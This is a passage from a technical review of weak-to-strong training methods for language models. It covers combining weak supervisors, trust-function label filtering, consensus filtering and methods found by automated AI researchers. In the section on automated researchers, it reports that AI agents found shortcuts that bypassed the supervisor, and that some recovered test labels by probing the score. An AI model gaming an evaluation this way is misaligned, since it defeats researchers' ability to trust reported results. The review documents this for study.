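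The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs, with and without the term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. The ceiling was 89.8%.

| Source of labels | Supervisor, % | Student, % | Student with confidence term, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 71.7 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.9 | 80.7 | 84.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.5 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
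| TinyLlama | 73.1 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| First three, averaged | | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| First three, FlyingSquid | | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| First three, Bayesian | | 81.9 | 85.0 |
| All five, averaged | | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| All five, FlyingSquid | | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| All five, Bayesian | | 83.1 | 86.6 |

With the confidence term, averaging all five supervisors produced a student one point better than the best single supervisor did, and 2.4 points better than picking one at random would have on average. Without the term, no combination of the five beat TinyLlama alone. With the term but only the first three supervisors, averaging did a point worse than OPT-1.3B alone. These one-point differences are small, since some results varied by more than that between runs. The Bayesian method had a clear advantage only with the confidence term.

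In these results, the five students trained without the confidence term ranked in the same order as their supervisors' accuracy. But on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT2-Large and OPT-1.3B were both right 64.2% of the time, and with the confidence term their students reached 65.1% and 70.4%. Real supervisors can therefore be equally accurate and still train students that differ considerably in accuracy. Pythia-1.4B, the worst supervisor on the science questions, trained the best CosmosQA student, at 73.1%. That beat both FlyingSquid (70.6%) and plain averaging, but not the Bayesian method (76.0%).

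Cui and colleagues found that pairs of supervisors agreed on about 75% of the science examples and took this as evidence that they complement each other. But two models that are each right 71% of the time would agree on only about 59% if their errors were independent. Agreement of 75% implies an error correlation of roughly 0.39, almost exactly the average that Kohli found among larger models. By Kohli's formula, the five supervisors are equivalent to about two independent votes. This is a rough calculation from a rounded figure, but it uses small models fine-tuned on the same task, as most weak-to-strong experiments do.

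The classification experiments used equal weights, which need no true labels, but the weights in the second task did depend on them. In that task, a Llama-2-7B student extracted details such as times and names from requests to a home assistant, and the researchers set the weights according to the weak models' performance. The weights follow the order of PGR among students trained on each supervisor with the confidence term, and calculating PGR requires true labels. They don't follow the supervisors' own scores, since BLOOM-1B1 had the lowest F1 but shared the highest weight. Switching from equal weights to these raised F1 from 71.5 to 72.1, less than the variation between runs. The best single supervisor gave 70.2.

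On the same task, one supervisor made a combination worse. In joint decoding, the supervisors propose outputs and score them together, and the student trains on the highest-scoring output. Adding TinyLlama to the other four supervisors lowered the student's F1 from 71.1 to 67.1. When TinyLlama could propose outputs but not score them, the student's F1 was 70.6. TinyLlama's own F1 was the second highest of the five, so a trainer who knew every supervisor's reliability would still have had no reason to exclude it.

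### Building supervisors that complement each other

A trainer can create new supervisors that make different mistakes, rather than combine existing ones. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts AdaBoost, an older method that trains a series of classifiers, with each one trained to put more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *EnsemW2S* applies this to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. After training each supervisor, the method gives more weight to the tokens that supervisor got wrong and uses those weights to sample the next supervisor's training data.

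Write ε for a supervisor's weighted error rate on the training tokens and ε₀ for the error rate of the same model before fine-tuning. The supervisor's weight is

log((1 − ε)/ε) − log((1 − ε₀)/ε₀)

The first term is the log-odds weight from Dawid and Skene's model with two classes. The second term makes the weight zero for a supervisor that performs as well as the original model, rather than for one that performs at chance, because chance is almost meaningless when there are thousands of possible tokens. If the original model is wrong on 40% of tokens, a supervisor that is wrong on 20% gets a weight of 0.98 and one that is wrong on 30% gets 0.44. To label a new question, the method takes a weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities for each token.

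These weights depend on true labels from the supervisors' own training data. The researchers also use a validation set to decide how many supervisors to train, up to five. The method doesn't need true labels for the questions that the supervisors later label, but it assumes that the supervisors' error rates on their training data predict their performance on those questions.

Using an ensemble of 3B supervisors instead of a single one raised a Qwen2.5-7B student's accuracy from 56.7% to 58.7% on ARC science questions, from 85.0% to 88.1% on Quartz questions about cause and effect, and from 62.9% to 65.0% on mathematics. On all three, the ensemble-trained student came within a point of its ceiling. When the supervisors learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones, the gains were 1.3 points on ARC and 2.4 on Quartz.

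Agrawal and colleagues also trained the student on the supervisors' true labels without any weak labels, and it reached 56.0%, 83.5% and 62.9%. Adding a single supervisor's labels gained at most 1.5 points, and nothing on mathematics, while adding the ensemble's labels gained between 2.1 and 4.6 points. This doesn't show whether the ensemble would beat the best member of a varied pool, because the single supervisor was an ordinary one. RAVEN provides a closer test because it was compared with training on the best supervisor alone, and it did slightly better on average.

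### Filtering one supervisor's labels

Filtering can change which supervisor is best. Suppose supervisor A is right 80% of the time, but the trainer can't tell which of its labels are wrong. Supervisor B is right only 70% of the time, but the trainer can identify a half of its labels that is 95% correct, while the other half is 45% correct. A is better if the student has to learn from every label, but B provides a cleaner training set if half the labels are enough. However, the kept examples may be unusually easy, so the student could learn less from them than their accuracy suggests.

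Uzunoğlu and colleagues try to identify that better half with trust functions. A trust function is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's hidden state (its internal representation) at the last token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers train it on a source dataset where true labels show whether each of the supervisor's answers was right. They then use it to score the supervisor's labels on a new dataset and keep the highest-scoring ones.

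For world knowledge, the network learned from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and scored answers to questions from five other multiple-choice datasets. With a 0.6B Qwen3 supervisor, 98% of the labels the network kept were correct, although the supervisor answered only 52.6% of the test questions correctly. The table gives the students' average accuracy across the five datasets. The OLMo2 students had a 1B supervisor, and the Qwen3 students had the 0.6B one.

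| Training labels | OLMo2-7B, % | OLMo2-13B, % | Qwen3-8B, % | Qwen3-14B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| Random weak labels | 69.3 | 74.7 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Labels on which two supervisors agree | 70.9 | 76.7 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| Most confident weak labels, with demonstrations | 72.0 | 77.9 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Most trusted weak labels | 73.7 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 87.0 |

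Trust filtering nearly matched true labels in all four cases. Filtering by agreement, which needs no true labels, helped the OLMo2 students but was worse than random selection for the two Qwen3 students. The supervisor's own confidence, measured after giving it five fixed demonstrations, was almost as good as the trust function for Qwen3-8B but three points worse for OLMo2-13B.

A trust function trained on MMLU meets the strict no-labels condition on the new datasets, since their true labels can't change its scores. But using it assumes that the supervisor represents correct answers similarly on MMLU and the new dataset. Trust scores became less reliable when functions were transferred between different kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The reported chess scores come from a trust function trained on labelled puzzles from the same distribution, so they don't meet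 the strict condition.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces doubtful labels instead of dropping them. A classifier built on the student estimates the probability that the student already knows the answer. If this exceeds 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a smoothed label that gives 90% weight to the supervisor's label and 10% to a weighted average of the labels on similar examples. The classifier learns from true labels on ARC, while the tests use other datasets.

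With a 1.8B supervisor and a 14B student, the method raised PGR from 45% to 71% on SciQ science questions, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA. Smoothing without the classifier gave 63%, 31% and 21%. Smoothing uses only weak labels, so more than half of the gain on SciQ and BoolQ didn't depend on true labels from ARC. On CosmosQA, smoothing alone didn't raise PGR.

The classifier can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. The usual test is how often it scores a question the student can answer above one the student can't. After training on ARC, the classifier did this 89% of the time on SciQ but only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A trainer without true labels for GSM8K would have no direct way to notice this failure.

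### Consensus among supervisors and among neighbours

With several supervisors, one can filter labels by how much the supervisors agree. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) combine this with information from similar examples. They train a model to score each step of an argument about whether turning down one gene affects another. Six labellers judge each step. Three are the same 32B language model with different prompts, and the other three are smaller models that continue the argument from that step several times to see how often they reach the right answer.

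The first score, supervisor consensus, is 1 minus the variance of the six votes, coded 0 and 1. A unanimous vote scores 1, a five-to-one split 0.86 and an even split 0.75. The second, neighbourhood consensus, is the average of the first score over the 20 most similar steps. It measures how much the labellers tend to agree on similar steps, even if they disagree on the step being scored. Classing each score as high or low divides the labels into four groups.

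Keeping only labels with high scores on both measures left 62% of the data. A model trained on them helped select arguments with an F1 of about 64% on a cell type absent from its training data, almost the same as with all the labels. Adding disputed steps from neighbourhoods with high consensus improved the result, although those steps were poor training data alone. The filter therefore shouldn't discard every label on which supervisors disagree.

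In a separate test, the researchers chose whole arguments to represent the four groups more evenly. With 100,000 of the 351,000 arguments, F1 was about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for the full set. When a different model generated the arguments, the smaller sets did slightly worse than the full set (68.4% and 69.7% against 70.6%). The main benefit seems to be that training needs less data.

All six labellers use the true final answer, so this isn't label-free supervision, even though nobody supplies true labels for the steps. One of the labelling models has 32 billion parameters and the student has 4 billion, so it also isn't weak-to-strong training in the usual sense. A more basic problem is that the filter could miss errors the supervisors share. A mistake that every supervisor makes gets the highest possible consensus score, and if they make it throughout a neighbourhood, the second score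 won't reveal it either.

### Methods found by automated researchers

Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to use weak labels, and two of the methods they found resemble the approaches above. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The agents searched on a dataset for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers reserved the mathematics and coding datasets for testing whether methods transferred, because the agents had found shortcuts on them that bypassed the supervisor.

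One method, called EM posterior, treats the supervisor as a noisy channel that receives the true label and outputs a possibly wrong one. The method first asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. The answers give a prior, the probability of each label before considering the supervisor's label. It then estimates the supervisor's error rates, which can vary between examples according to the supervisor's confidence and how consistently the student answers. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with these error rates.

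Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better. On examples like this, the supervisor picks A 80% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. If it picks B, the probability that A is better becomes

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44

The student therefore trains on a nearly even label instead of a firm "B". After training, the method re-estimates the error rates from the student's new predictions, recalculates the labels and repeats the process once. Dawid and Skene's model also alternates between estimating labels and error rates, but it needs several supervisors, whereas here the student's predictions serve as the second set of labels. If the student shares the supervisor's mistakes, their agreement will make those mistakes look correct.

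The other method is a filter called overlap density, a name from Shin, Cooper and Sala's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). They suppose that some examples contain both an easy pattern and a hard one that only the student can use. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these overlapping examples correctly. The student can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to examples that lack the easy one.

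The agents' filter favours examples whose weak labels are predictable from the student's representations and match those of their neighbours. It also favours examples with many close neighbours and those on which the supervisor is moderately confident, at around 89%. It doesn't test for the two patterns directly. The student trains on the top half, balanced between the two classes. Balancing prevents the filter from keeping only one answer, but the filter could still keep systematic mistakes, because they can also be predictable and match their neighbours.

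EM posterior reached a PGR of 0.78 and overlap density reached 0.75. Both scores were well above the researchers' own 0.23 but below the agents' best result of 0.97. The agents' best method also transferred to mathematics and, less well, to coding. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much worse on coding.

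In the production trial, Wen and colleagues used the EM posterior method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on preferences about helpfulness. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only asked it for a one-token choice between A and B.

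EM posterior and overlap density can run without true labels, but the agents' PGR scores came from true labels and could influence every design choice, including which signals to use and how many examples to keep. Some agents recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limits were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of searching. The results therefore show that effective methods exist for this dataset, but not that a trainer could have identified them without labels. The agents also had only one supervisor, so they never had to choose between several.

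### Using label scores to rank supervisors

A trainer could use a label filter to choose between supervisors by averaging the scores it gives each supervisor's labels. If trust functions give one supervisor's labels an average 75% probability of being correct and another's 70%, those averages estimate the supervisors' accuracy, not their teaching value. Each supervisor also needs its own trust function, because their hidden states differ, and the functions may be wrong by different amounts. On mathematics, the scores differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 11 to 14 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a five-point difference. To choose a supervisor for filtered training, the trainer should average the scores of only the labels that the filter would keep, using the same number of labels for each supervisor.

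Other scores need more adjustment. The probability that the student knows an answer is the same whichever supervisor labels the question, so averaging it can't rank supervisors. The trainer could instead check how often each supervisor agrees with the student on questions the student probably knows. Supervisor consensus is also the same for every supervisor on a given question. The nearest equivalent is how often each supervisor matches the majority, which again favors supervisors that share errors. With the EM posterior, the trainer could average the probability that each supervisor's label is correct, but a supervisor that shares the student's mistakes would score too high.

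The experiments described here use these scores to select or correct labels, and don't test them as rankings of supervisors. The closest is the work of Shin and colleagues, who rank sources of examples by their estimated share of overlapping examples. Their algorithm samples each source once and then repeatedly returns to the one with the highest value of

estimated share + √(2 log T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often it has already sampled that source. The second term gives neglected sources another chance. They report that choosing sources this way made weakly labelled data more useful on various datasets. But they keep the supervisor fixed and vary the examples, whereas a trainer choosing a supervisor would do the opposite.
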